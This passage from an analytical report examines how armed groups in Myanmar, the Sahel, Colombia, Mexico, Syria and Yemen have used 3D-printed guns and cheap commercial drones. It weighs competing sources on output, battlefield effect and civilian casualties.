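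Printing did less to increase output. A trained machinist with a supply of steel tube could match or exceed a printer's output, and the finished carbine still contained metal parts that somebody had to shape. The maker's skill also remained important. According to The Diplomat, a well-made printed gun can be comparable to a factory-made one, but most have defects.

### Are printed guns ready for sustained combat?

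Veillon (2026) gives printed guns much more weight in *From Filament to Firepower*. Veillon, a former US Marine infantryman who now works for the US Army Corps of Engineers, was writing in a personal capacity. The first well-known printed gun, a brittle plastic pistol released in 2013, fired a single shot and could injure its user. Since then, printers have become cheaper, plastics have become stronger, and hobbyists have revised their designs much as volunteers improve open-source software. Veillon writes that some of today's guns last for thousands of rounds and that their owners can repair them in the field by replacing worn parts.

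Veillon argues more broadly that an armed group unable to buy or capture rifles needs only a gun that is good enough. On this view, if the group can make more guns, a government gains little by seizing a cache, and counts of captured weapons become a poor measure of the group's strength. Myanmar is the main example, and Veillon thinks groups there are coming to treat gunmaking as a lasting capability instead of a stopgap.

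Veillon accepts that printed guns are not yet common on the battlefield, do not replace arms trafficking on a large scale, and still have trouble with sustained fire, harsh weather and quality control. Veillon and The Diplomat therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both hold that the best printed guns are good, but they differ on how well those guns represent what fighters in the jungle carry. Claims that a printed gun can last thousands of rounds apply to guns made carefully, with good materials and steady electricity. When a *New York Times* reporter visited the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force's workshop in Myanmar, the generator had stopped and nobody knew when the power would return.

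The evidence from Myanmar does not show groups replacing their losses quickly either. If one workshop needs two weeks to make a gun, ten workshops would need 12 weeks to replace the 60 carbines seized in September 2023. They could go faster by working on several guns at once, but no published report describes a group rebuilding a lost cache. The engineer's switch to drones also suggests that, for at least one skilled maker, gun printing was a stopgap rather than a lasting capability.

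Ammunition is the harder problem, because cartridges normally come from specialised factories. Veillon argues that governments can no longer count on a shortage of cartridges to hold armed groups back, since hobbyists now share ways to make working ammunition from recycled or freely sold components. Veillon concedes that the results are still inconsistent and dangerous, but says groups can learn with practice. The argument has some support from parts of Pakistan, where, according to video evidence cited by the Small Arms Survey, workshops reload used cartridges on a large scale for sale.

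However, even people who know how to reload cartridges need gunpowder and primers, the small charges that ignite the powder. A Pakistani workshop with a market nearby can get them far more easily than a militia under blockade. In Sagaing, the army strictly inspected incoming goods and restricted shipments of metal. A member of the donation-funded group there told VOA that it could usually find iron but was short of gunpowder, which came from India and the Thai border. The price of raw materials had tripled, and 35 grams of gunpowder cost more than $150.

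Practice was also dangerous. An explosion in a workshop seriously injured several members of one Sagaing militia and destroyed much of its raw material. An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, written almost two years after the coup, described fighters who welded scrap steel into mortar rounds with the help of online videos. Several had been injured, and one had died while testing a shell. Most of these accidents involved bombs and shells, which are more dangerous to make than cartridges, so they are only a rough guide to how many people would die making small-arms ammunition.

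The printed carbine also cannot fire the cartridges used in the army's rifles, so fighters who capture those rifles have little reason to keep looking for 9mm rounds.

Veillon recommends that governments stop relying on removing design files and instead control physical supplies, particularly primers and propellants. Such controls can work only if armed groups find those supplies hard to make, as the fighters in Sagaing did.

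## How did cheap drones help Myanmar's resistance, and how did the army recover?

Drones became a main weapon in Myanmar's war, first for the resistance and later for the army. Bata and Figueiredo found that armed groups there have flown drones at one of the highest rates in the world since the 2021 coup. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) covers three phases up to mid-2025: early drone use by the resistance, its major offensives, and the army's counter-offensives. Arnold, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, plainly sympathises with the resistance but records its failures as well as its successes.

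Arnold ranks Myanmar second in the world by treating Russia and Ukraine as one war, while ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts the two countries separately and ranks Myanmar third. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups at over 600 places. It counts all strikes on one place on one day as a single event. It also records strikes made during a firefight as battles, so the total leaves out drones supporting infantry, which probably did the most to win ground.

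### Farm drones against fortified posts, 2021 to 2023

The army began the war with jets, helicopters and a few Chinese military drones for reconnaissance, and nobody could challenge it in the air. Arnold thinks this strength made its commanders slow to see any use for cheap drones. The new resistance groups at first relied on home-made bombs to attack convoys and foot patrols. These bombs could kill soldiers on the move but not those who stayed inside a fortified post.

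Drones gave the groups a way to reach those posts. Many people already knew how to fly Chinese farm drones. Fighters bought these and smaller camera drones online and brought them across the Thai and Chinese borders. ACLED dates the first reported resistance drone strike to December 2021, in the Sagaing region. A farm drone cost about $3,000 in 2023, roughly the black-market price of one automatic weapon, and crews could reuse it if it returned.

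Home-made bombs still caused most of the army's casualties in these years, but drones were a constant threat. When they had nothing to drop, some groups flew unarmed drones over bunkers to wear the soldiers down. In October 2022 a local militia announced on Facebook that a drone strike had killed five soldiers, and released footage, according to Fulcrum's *Resistance Forces in Myanmar*. Videos like this attracted donations and imitators, which also gave groups a reason to exaggerate.

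By early 2023 the army was giving up parts of the countryside and pulling its soldiers back to towns and highways, the kind of retreat Hammes warned about. Arnold concludes that by mid-2023 the army had missed its chance to crush the uprising, and that drones helped the new groups survive the early months, when many rebellions collapse. The army was also losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them and had a vast area to cover, so the uprising might have survived without drones, though probably in a weaker form.

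Drones alone could not take a well-defended town. Most of the newer groups lacked cartridges, mortars and artillery, and the National Unity Government never managed to merge its scattered units into larger formations. According to the briefing note *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*, the groups' independence encouraged invention but also split command and made large joint operations hard to organise.

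### Operation 1027

The Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, which fights for the Kokang Chinese, are older ethnic armies that had mostly kept to ceasefires since the coup. On 27 October 2023 they entered the war in force with Operation 1027, a surprise offensive in northern Shan State, on the Chinese border. Within a couple of weeks they had reportedly seized more than 150 military outposts and several key towns (Myers 2023, *The Myanmar Military Is Facing Death by a Thousand Cuts*).

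The alliance had spent months buying farm drones in bulk from Chinese shops, and it drew on the experience of People's Defence Forces that joined the attack. Earlier drone strikes had been isolated raids, but crews now flew large numbers of drones against many positions at once. They bombed garrisons and held off counter-attacks until infantry could surround a base and overrun it. A soldier who retreated from one battle told ACLED that "bombs were dropping from the drones one batch after another like rain."

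Arnold, citing a news report, estimates that the alliance probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the operation, or about 200 a day over 100 days of fighting. Others give 25,000, a figure from the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, who admitted that drones had forced his troops to retreat, the Oman Observer reported. He was explaining a defeat, so he had reason to stress a weapon his army was not ready for. Neither figure comes from a published count, but both sides agree that the war had not seen bombing on this scale before.

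The alliance also had other advantages. Its members had prepared carefully and attacked together, and they used captured mortars and artillery against the next base. The army had already lost many soldiers in nearly three years of war, and its aircraft could not cover so many battles at once. It had also concentrated many of its forces in the north-east, so defeat there weakened it everywhere. Even China, angry about online fraud gangs on its border, seemed for a time to have turned against the generals.

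Drones seem to have been necessary but not sufficient for the rebels' gains. The newer groups had flown them for almost two years but could rarely take a fortified town. The ethnic armies had organisation and decades of experience, but before they had drones they lacked the firepower to drive the army out of its hilltop bases. Once they had drones as well, the alliance took dozens of towns. However, the army was also much more tired in 2023 than it had been before the coup.

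The importance of drones varied from town to town. Drones allowed resistance fighters to take Shadaw, in eastern Myanmar, without a firefight. At Falam in Chin State, in April 2025, the army kept its jammers running and bombed constantly from jets, but the attackers captured the army's last base there with small arms and good positioning.

Success in the north-east set off offensives elsewhere. Resistance groups seized nearly 100 towns in the first eight months of 2024. According to a BBC estimate that Arnold cites, by the end of that year they held over 40 percent of the country, the army had stable control of only 21 percent, and the rest was contested.

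Some groups also tried to hit the air force on the ground. In November 2024 they sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army division's base at Meiktila, in central Myanmar, and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. The raid took almost a year to plan, and they lost a dozen drones in trials and combat. Arnold thinks such attacks were too infrequent to keep the jets from flying.

### The army copies its enemies

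Operation 1027 showed the generals what cheap drones could do in large numbers. In mid-2024 the army bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China and refitted them for war. That July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare in the capital, Naypyidaw, to train field units and rewrite their tactics. Arnold thinks it is significant that an army general commands the directorate, because the aim was to give ground troops many small drones.

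Copying was cheap for a state. Resistance groups paid between $3,000 per drone in 2023 and about $6,250 in 2025. At those prices the whole batch would have cost between $6 million and $19 million, and a bulk buyer probably paid less. The Stimson Center's *Too Little, Too Late* cites a UN estimate that Russia had sold the generals $406 million in arms since the coup and China $267 million. Even the higher estimate for the drones is less than 3 percent of those sales combined.

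The directorate soon fielded its own weapons. *Myanmar's drone warfare directorate rolls out new UCAV* (Davis) describes a locally made drone that crashes into its target, first seen in western Myanmar in December 2024 and in the east a month later. Some of the army's improvised drones closely resembled ones that resistance groups had long been building. Resistance fighters took this as proof that the army had copied them, but ACLED notes that both sides may have used the same foreign sources. *‘Made in China’* (Aung Thura, 2025) reports that China denies selling drones directly to the army.

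The army's defences improved as well. It had owned some jammers since the early years of the war, but too few to matter. From 2024 it deployed newer Russian and Chinese models, and by mid-2025 almost all its major bases had jammers with a range of up to 1,000 metres. They worked best around fortified positions and main supply roads, the targets that drones had allowed the resistance to attack. One small group in Sagaing told ACLED that it went back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones. Richer organisations such as the Kachin Independence Army, an ethnic army in the far north, could cope better. Arnold also faults the resistance for complacently keeping the same tactics and not adopting the newer drones that were changing the war in Ukraine.

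### China closes the shop

The resistance and the army both bought their drones in China. In September 2024 a Myanmar deputy minister visited China and asked it to stop drone parts and other goods with military uses from reaching the rebels. China began to restrict these goods at the border that November. Myanmar's government reportedly also ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported them.

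The price of a farm drone for combat roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. A group with $5,000 a month in donations, like the one in Sagaing that VOA interviewed, could have bought five drones every three months at the old price and four every five months at the new one, if it bought nothing else. The export rules caused part of the increase, but Myanmar's currency was also losing value and closed border crossings forced smugglers onto longer routes.

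China also restricted the supply of guns and cartridges, which may have hurt the resistance more. *Misreading Myanmar's War* (2026), by Lucas Myers, a China specialist at the University of Maryland, describes how the United Wa State Army, a neutral ethnic army that depends on Beijing, obtained arms from China and passed them to the Three Brotherhood Alliance, the groups behind Operation 1027. The alliance passed some on to the People's Defence Forces. The Wa stopped by early 2025 under heavy Chinese pressure. Cartridges had been scarce before that. About three years into the war, three fighters told an RFA reporter that they had nine bullets between them (*Military advances force evacuation of villages in Myanmar's Shan state*).

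### Conscripts, jets and the counter-offensives

The army also needed men, and it announced conscription in February 2024. Arnold estimates that it had sent more than 70,000 conscripts into its offensives by mid-2025, about as many combat soldiers as Ye Myo Hein had estimated for the entire army in 2023. ACLED was more sceptical in July 2025 and found that the law still did not bring in enough recruits to replace the army's losses. A month later, Michaels (2025), in *Myanmar's war to nowhere*, wrote that the army had rebuilt its depleted units with conscripts. Both could be right if new soldiers were arriving while others continued to die or desert.

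The army also used more conventional air power at the same time. ACLED recorded 197 air strikes by the army in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in the same months of 2025. Reconnaissance drones made these strikes more accurate, and Modern Diplomacy's *Human-Wave Assaults and Drones Signal Myanmar Junta’s Battlefield Comeback* (2025) reports that junior commanders could now call in aircraft faster. In Bhamo, a town in Kachin State, drones with night vision and heat-sensing cameras slowed a Kachin army attack that had begun well.

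By now resistance groups had moved into the demanding middle of Biddle's scale. They were defending towns, which gave the army large fixed targets. *Human‑wave attacks and drones*, a report by the Burmese news organisation DVB, describes the fighting at Pazun Myaung, a village in central Myanmar, in October 2025. The army bombarded rebel positions with artillery and drones for seven days, then sent in wave after wave of infantry. The report's account is based on two rebels who were there.

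Between June and August 2025 the army retook several strategic towns in Shan and Karenni states and reopened important highways, including one to Thailand. It had still not won back most of the towns it had lost the year before, or the rural areas around them. Drones were less useful in those rural areas because resistance fighters could scatter and go back to ambushing convoys.

### The war since August 2025

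The army's advance continued through the autumn. Ta'ang fighters took Kyaukme, on the main trade route to China, after several months of hard fighting in 2024, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. The army retook it in three weeks, and Asia Times (2026) dates the recapture of Kyaukme and neighbouring Hsipaw to October 2025. That month the Ta'ang army signed a ceasefire under Chinese auspices and promised to hand over more towns.

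Falam fell to the army in April 2026, after six months of shelling, air strikes and infantry assaults. The retreating fighters blamed a shortage of ammunition above all. By July the army had recaptured about 27 towns in total, according to ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026), but it has not fully restored its administration in them. It lost nearly 100 towns in the first eight months of 2024 alone. ACLED expected the army to keep the upper hand in the short term but thought a decisive victory unlikely. Myers estimated in June that the resistance still controlled between a third and a half of the country.

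Many resistance units have returned to guerrilla war. Resistance groups are also trying to repair their divisions. In March 2026 the National Unity Government and four ethnic armies formed a council whose first task is a joint military strategy. Min Aung Hlaing, who moved from army chief to president in April, offered peace talks. Thirteen ethnic armies had joined the talks by the end of July, none of which was fighting the army at the time.

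Reports from the last weeks of 2026 show that neither side is close to winning the war. In early November the army was attacking supply routes between central Myanmar and Chin State (DVB, *Military counteroffensive targets Magway-Chin corridor to choke off supply routes*, 2026). Later that month the Kachin army took an outpost in northern Shan State and cut a military supply route from Mandalay (DVB, *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State*, 2026). In Rakhine, the western state that the Arakan Army has mostly controlled since 2024, the junta's all-out offensive had gained little after three months (Myanmar Now, *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway*, 2026).

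Drones are still spreading to new uses. Resistance officials say the army turned to FPV drones south of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, in November, after heavy infantry losses and after stray shells landed in Thailand and drew sharp warnings from Bangkok (Karen News, *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026). If their account is accurate, the army was using drones as a more precise substitute for artillery.

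### The toll on civilians

ACLED estimated in mid-2025 that the fighting since the coup had killed at least 80,000 people. The army's drone strikes killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians. The civilian share, over 80 percent, is probably too high, because the count excludes drone strikes during battles, which would have killed mostly fighters.

Aircraft have killed far more people. According to figures Arnold cites from Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, nearly 500 air strikes on communities had killed over 4,000 civilians by 2025. The charity estimates that drones carry out about a third of aerial attacks on civilians. The targets have included hospitals, schools, monasteries and camps for displaced people. More than 3.5 million people are displaced inside the country. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) cites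 a report that arson has destroyed over 125,000 homes since the coup.

The violence has continued as the army has recovered. In the first half of 2026 ACLED recorded more than a dozen mass killings by the army, in which over 450 civilians died. Jets now attack in groups of two to five and return to the same target, so there are fewer strikes but each kills more people. In late November a series of strikes on rebel-held areas killed 49 people and injured more than 90, according to Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026).

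The army also uses cheap paramotors, which are paragliders with an engine, to fly soldiers over villages, where they drop bombs by hand. The Guardian (2026) reported that ACLED's data show two such incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025. The human rights group Fortify Rights wants governments to check that their sanctions stop parts for these machines, according to The Week's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians* (2026). Resistance drones have also harmed civilians. In November 2023 a jammer disrupted an armed drone over the border town of Muse, and the drone crashed into a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk.

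### Which cause of the reversal mattered most?

Arnold attributes the army's recovery to putting drones into its field units everywhere and learning to combine them with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Chinese and Russian help made both changes possible. Myers accepts that drones and conscripts were important but gives more weight to the resistance's divisions, its shortage of arms, and China's turn against it. Myers puts China first because Beijing made the other two problems worse.

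The order of events cannot show how much each likely cause contributed to the recovery, because these causes all appeared within about a year of one another and before the army's main gains.

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The army announces conscription |
| Mid-2024 | It buys farm drones in bulk and sets up its drone directorate |
| August 2024 | China's foreign minister visits, and Chinese support deepens |
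| November 2024 | China restricts drone parts at the border |
| Early 2025 | The Kokang sign a ceasefire, and the Wa stop passing on weapons |
| June to August 2025 | The army retakes strategic towns |

Lashio, the biggest prize of Operation 1027, went back to the army through a settlement with the Kokang that China reportedly mediated, so drones cannot explain its return. Resistance forces took Falam in 2025 despite the army's jets and jammers, then lost it in 2026 when they ran short of ammunition, though the army had also become stronger by then. The Arakan Army, which Beijing has not managed to push out of the war, is holding most of Rakhine against an army with the same drones, jammers and conscripts that succeeded elsewhere. These cases favour Myers's ranking. But the Arakan Army is also among the strongest and best organised rebel forces, which may explain its resilience as much as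 its distance from Chinese pressure does.

Arnold's case is stronger for the smaller groups in central Myanmar. They could no longer use their drones near army bases, could not afford to replace them and had little else that could reach a fortified post. ACLED attributes the fall in resistance drone strikes to both jamming and supply disruption, but the two effects cannot be separated in its figures.

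China and drones also partly overlap as explanations. China was the main source of drones for both sides, and it helped the army build its own while making drones scarce and expensive for the resistance. China's leverage had limits, since the Kachin army kept fighting and took over rare earth mines that Chinese industry relies on. The army depends on imports for its fuel and many of its weapons, and by June 2026 Myers was already reporting severe fuel shortages.

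## What have drones done for armed groups in other conflicts?

According to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), 469 armed groups used drones in an attack at least once in the five years to late 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The total includes gangs, militias and cartels as well as rebel armies. Armed groups flew drones in at least 17 countries in 2025.

A group needs only one drone attack to enter ACLED's count, so a militia that tried a drone once and gave up counts as much as the Houthis. The total is a good guide to how easily groups can get drones and try them, but it does not show how often they fly them, what they hit or whether they gain anything. It also depends on how fragmented each war is. The ICRC counts only 383 groups of humanitarian concern worldwide, so ACLED's total must include many groups too small or short-lived for that list. Myanmar's scattered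 resistance probably accounts for a good number of them.

ACLED calls the growth since 2020 exponential. But if 58 groups were new in 2025, the other 411 started earlier, an average of roughly 100 a year over the previous four years. It seems that fewer groups are taking up drones for the first time, while some that already had them use them much more. Government forces remain active too, taking part in 74 percent of violent events in 2025, the highest share since ACLED began covering the whole world.

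Counts of attacks also vary with the definition. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of armed groups' drone attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa. ACLED had recorded over 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups in Myanmar alone by mid-2025. Both figures can be right only if there were more than 21,000 attacks worldwide or the 90 percent covers a much narrower set of groups.

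### Mali and its neighbours

In September 2023, fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, dropped two bombs from a small drone on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither exploded. JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026, according to unpublished ACLED data in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, Reuters, 2026). Attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist movement in northern Mali, and its predecessors bring the total to 235. Together, these groups averaged about six attacks a month, compared with about 50 a month in Myanmar between the first reported resistance strike and mid-2025.

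*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) covers a wider area that reaches Lake Chad. It documents 245 incidents up to early July 2026, mostly by JNIM, the Azawad front and two branches of the Islamic State. Sixty-nine percent hit fixed sites such as bases, outposts and militia camps. ADF Magazine cites an analysis in which attacks make up 41 percent of insurgents' drone use in the region and intelligence-gathering about 22 percent.

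JNIM mostly drops bombs from reusable drones, which lets it attack often with few drones, but it has shown no new ability in over a year. The Azawad front attacks less often but more precisely. Of the pilots they could assess across the region, Lyammouri and Milnes rated 71 percent as basic in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025.

In March 2026 the Azawad front sent about 25 drones against an army camp at Gao airport, the largest such attack in the region. Satellite images from the next day showed no major damage to the airport. Lyammouri and Milnes used Ukrainian training data to estimate that the attack required a team of about 54 people, including 18 pilots, and 180 practice drones. The pilots would have needed about 8,600 hours of practice in total, or almost 480 hours each, which is 12 weeks of full-time work. If each drone cost $500, the practice drones and the attacking ones together cost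 about $100,000. These are modelled figures, but they suggest that getting the drones was easier than building the unit that flew them, much as Biddle's work would predict.

Lyammouri and Milnes note that the damage from such firsts is often minimal. They think the groups are now held back more by a shortage of drones than by a lack of skill. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and nobody in the Sahel has an industry or a sponsor that could supply drones on that scale. Government forces used dedicated counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 cases, so the groups have had little practice against a serious defence.

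Insurgents made their biggest gains in April 2026, when JNIM and the Azawad front attacked together across Mali. They seized several towns and killed the defence minister near the capital. In the north they drove Russian troops out of Kidal, which the army had recaptured in November 2023. The drone footage that the Azawad front released from Kidal shows only four strikes. Simultaneous ground attacks by two allied forces explain the result better than four strikes do, although the front may not have published all its footage.

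Russian and Malian forces have already retaken some of that territory, Lewis (2026) reports in *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*. (Africa Corps is the Russian defence ministry's force in Mali.) Air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week in the year before the offensive to almost 16 a week after it, and the resulting deaths rose from under 25 a week to more than 60. Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that cheap drones have deprived governments in the region of their air superiority. Insurgents can now threaten parked aircraft and fuel depots, but in Mali the government side flew more strikes after April than before. Conflict Insights Group, the American research organisation that produced the analysis Lewis reports, expects the rise in civilian deaths to help the insurgents recruit.

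Even for well-known attacks, it can be unclear whether armed groups used drones as weapons. In January 2026, Islamic State fighters on motorcycles stormed the airport and air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and damaged at least three hangars. ADF Magazine reported nearly a dozen armed drones. ACLED noted that some accounts described only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, and Lyammouri and Milnes found that sources disagreed over whether the drones were used to attack or only for surveillance.

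### How methods spread from Ukraine

The Azawad front's spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. The movement first used attack drones about ten months later, in a battle with Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel. In September 2026 CNN reported that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the front in northern Mali and that one operator said they had helped take Kidal.

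JNIM's first drone attack came before the separatists had used their training, so Ukrainian help cannot explain how armed drones reached the region. It may explain why the separatists, who started later, became more skilled than JNIM, though Reuters could not establish whether JNIM had received any of the same training. UN experts reported in 2025 that the Islamic State had also sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its branches in the region.

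allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) argues that 15 specialists cannot change the character of the fighting, however good their supplies. The article also points out how useful the story is to Ukraine's opponents. Russia can explain its defeats by a Ukrainian hand, and Mali's military government can blame foreigners for its own failures. Ukrainian operators have a reason to claim credit, too. With every party inclined to talk up Ukraine's role, the modest estimate is probably the safer one.

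People who have no contact with Ukraine's government also learn from the war there. According to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the United Nations Mine Action Service in Colombia, foreign volunteers, mainly Mexicans and Colombians from criminal organisations, have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Nobody has published a figure for how many went or returned. Others learn by watching the war. One researcher who tracks Mexican cartels said it had served the cartels as a case study. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that in the Sahel one group can now adopt another's new method in as little as two months.

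### Colombia's two counts

Colombia's defence ministry recorded no armed drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. ACLED recorded one, 38 and 149 for the same years, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

The most likely reason is that the two figures cover different things. UNMAS describes the 333 as "effective" attacks on the public forces, and Latin America Reports' *Colombia's top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* (2026) defines these as attacks that struck a target or caused damage. The ministry can learn of them from its own soldiers and police, including minor ones at remote posts that never reach the news. ACLED works from published reports, and merging same-day strikes and filing others under battles lowers its total. But ACLED also includes attacks on rival groups and civilians,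 which the ministry's figure seems to leave out.

The ministry also reported 8,395 armed drone attacks in 2025, of which the 333 were effective, according to Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*. *Colombia Drone Warfare*, an assessment by the consultancy Grey Dynamics, describes the 8,395 as attempts. On those figures, about one attack in 25 succeeded. For 2024, however, UNMAS gives 119 incidents and 61 effective attacks, or about one in two. Better defences could hardly have caused so steep a fall in one year, so the ministry probably recorded many more kinds of event in 2025, perhaps including drones that soldiers saw or stopped.

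Few people have died in Colombia relative to the number of drone attacks. Colombian authorities documented 17 deaths and 225 injuries from improvised drone attacks by the main guerrilla groups between April 2024 and October 2025, according to Grey Dynamics. UNMAS attributes a much larger toll to drones, reporting that military casualties rose from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. But the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so these totals must include casualties from other causes.

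UNMAS concludes that the groups want to control the corridors that carry cocaine and illegally mined gold, not to defeat the state's forces. Drones help them harass police stations in towns and army patrols in the countryside. Almost every major armed group now has drones. ACLED recorded drone attacks in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Armed groups were present in 71 percent of the country's municipalities at the end of 2024, so drone attacks still occur in only a small part of the territory where these groups operate.

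After Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, breakaway factions gained some of their skills by recruiting former guerrillas who knew explosives. Their drones came from a fast-growing civilian market, in which the number of registered drones rose from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025. The factions combined a consumer product with existing bomb-making skills, which is an example of Cronin's open system.

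Civilians suffer from fighting between armed groups as well as from attacks on the state. In July 2025 a drone attack during a clash between two groups in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border, killed a child and injured 11 other people. Villagers cannot tell whether a drone is watching or about to attack, and a group that wants them to stay indoors or leave benefits from their fear without dropping anything.

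### Mexico's cartels

Mexican cartels fight over smuggling routes, extortion and local markets, and do not seek to govern the country. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, attributed 221 armed drone incidents between 2021 and 2025 to cartels and other criminal groups. Twenty-seven of these incidents killed a total of 77 people, and the rest, nearly nine in ten, killed nobody.

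In 136 of the 221 cases, the researchers could not name the group responsible. They linked 42 to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and about 28 to a smaller organisation, La Nueva Familia Michoacana. Most attacks targeted civilians, community defence forces and rival gangs. Attacks on police and soldiers were less common but seem to be increasing, and Mexico's army first acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, according to KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas.

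A cartel can gain more from emptying a village than from damaging an army post. La Nueva Familia carried out 20 drone attacks in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours in March, and only two in 2025. According to the NCITE report, it dropped more than 20 explosives in those three days. A presentation by the same centre, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), gives a figure of more than 40 and describes the aim as frightening civilians into leaving.

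Cartels buy drones from ordinary shops, with fewer restrictions than on guns. Mexican police have found workshops where the Jalisco cartel modified drones, and the cartel has dedicated drone operators. US officials tracked tens of thousands of drone flights near the US-Mexico border in 2025, compared with an average of 44 recorded drone attacks a year in all of Mexico. Even if cartels flew only a fraction of those flights, they probably use drones far more for surveillance and smuggling than for killing.

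According to the same presentation, cartels account for about 13 percent of all drone attacks by organisations that the United States designates as terrorist. That implies about 1,700 attacks by designated organisations worldwide. Resistance groups in Myanmar have carried out more than that, but the total excludes their attacks because they are not on the American list.

### Syria's rebel offensive

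The rebel victory in Syria was one of the fastest of recent years. On 27 November 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist movement that ruled Idlib in the north-west, attacked government lines with its allies. They took Aleppo, the country's second city, within days. Damascus fell on 8 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

HTS had its own drone unit, the Shaheen Brigades, which attacked vehicles and positions near the front. David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist, reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators to Idlib a few weeks earlier to help HTS. He also reported that Western intelligence sources thought this help had played only a modest part. HTS had other drones besides the Ukrainian ones, but nothing suggests that it bombed on the scale of Operation 1027 in Myanmar.

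The Syrian army was already failing. Its conscripts were poorly paid, and Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise only after Aleppo had fallen. Hezbollah, which had supplied some of his best infantry, had just suffered heavy losses in a war with Israel, and Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine. Rebels in the south, who had no comparable drone force, rose in early December and reached Damascus before HTS did. Their advance is the best evidence that the army would have collapsed in many places even without drones.

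Drones may still have started the collapse. A small attack can be enough to break an army that is close to collapse, and the first attacks near Aleppo could have spread panic far beyond the soldiers they hit. In early 2020, HTS lost a large part of its territory to Assad's army, which then had full Russian and Hezbollah support, until Turkish troops, artillery and drones halted the advance. By 2024 the rebels had better drones and better training, and Assad's allies were weaker. All of these changes helped the rebels, so comparing 2020 with 2024 cannot show how much the drones contributed.

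Turkish soldiers stayed in Idlib after 2020, giving HTS a refuge where it had almost five years to collect taxes, unify its command and train recruits at a military college before the offensive began.

### The Houthis' long reach

The Houthis did not win their territory with long-range drones and missiles. They took Yemen's capital in 2014, before they had such drones, with help from army units loyal to a former president. Their later offensive against Marib, an oil-producing province held by the government, failed to take its main city despite heavy use of drones and missiles.

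Drones and missiles gave the Houthis a way to hurt richer countries. They struck Saudi oil sites and, in January 2022, Abu Dhabi. Saudi air strikes on the Houthis stopped that April, when a UN-brokered truce began. The Saudis had other reasons to want to leave a seven-year war, but attacks on their oil industry made staying in it more damaging.

From November 2023 the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea. They sank four, chiefly with missiles, explosive boats and boarding parties. Shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half. A company will accept a long detour to avoid a small chance of losing a ship worth tens of millions of dollars, so cheap drones could add to the pressure even when defenders shot most of them down. In spring 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis for about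 seven weeks, then stopped under a deal in which the Houthis agreed not to attack American ships.

Most armed groups could not copy the Houthis, because they have no sponsor like Iran. The Houthis also govern the most populous part of Yemen and hold a coast beside one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. A group with the same drones in landlocked Burkina Faso would have no shipping to attack.

### What the groups gained, and for how long

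| Conflict | Who gained | What they gained | What else helped | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | The resistance, then the army | Towns and bases | Experienced ethnic armies, then Chinese support for the army | In part: the army has retaken about 27 towns |
| Mali | JNIM and the Azawad front | Several towns, and publicity | A joint ground offensive | In part: government and Russian forces have retaken some territory |
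| Niger and Lake Chad | Two Islamic State branches | Damage to bases, and publicity | Ground assaults, outside trainers | No territory that drones clearly won |
| Colombia | Most large armed groups | Casualties, and pressure on police and army along smuggling routes | Former guerrillas' skill with explosives | Attacks continued in 2026 |
| Mexico | Several cartels | Frightened or displaced villagers, harm to rivals | Money and easy access to shops | Unevenly: one cartel went from 20 attacks to two |
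| Syria | HTS and its allies | The whole government | A collapsing army, a Turkish-protected refuge | Yes |
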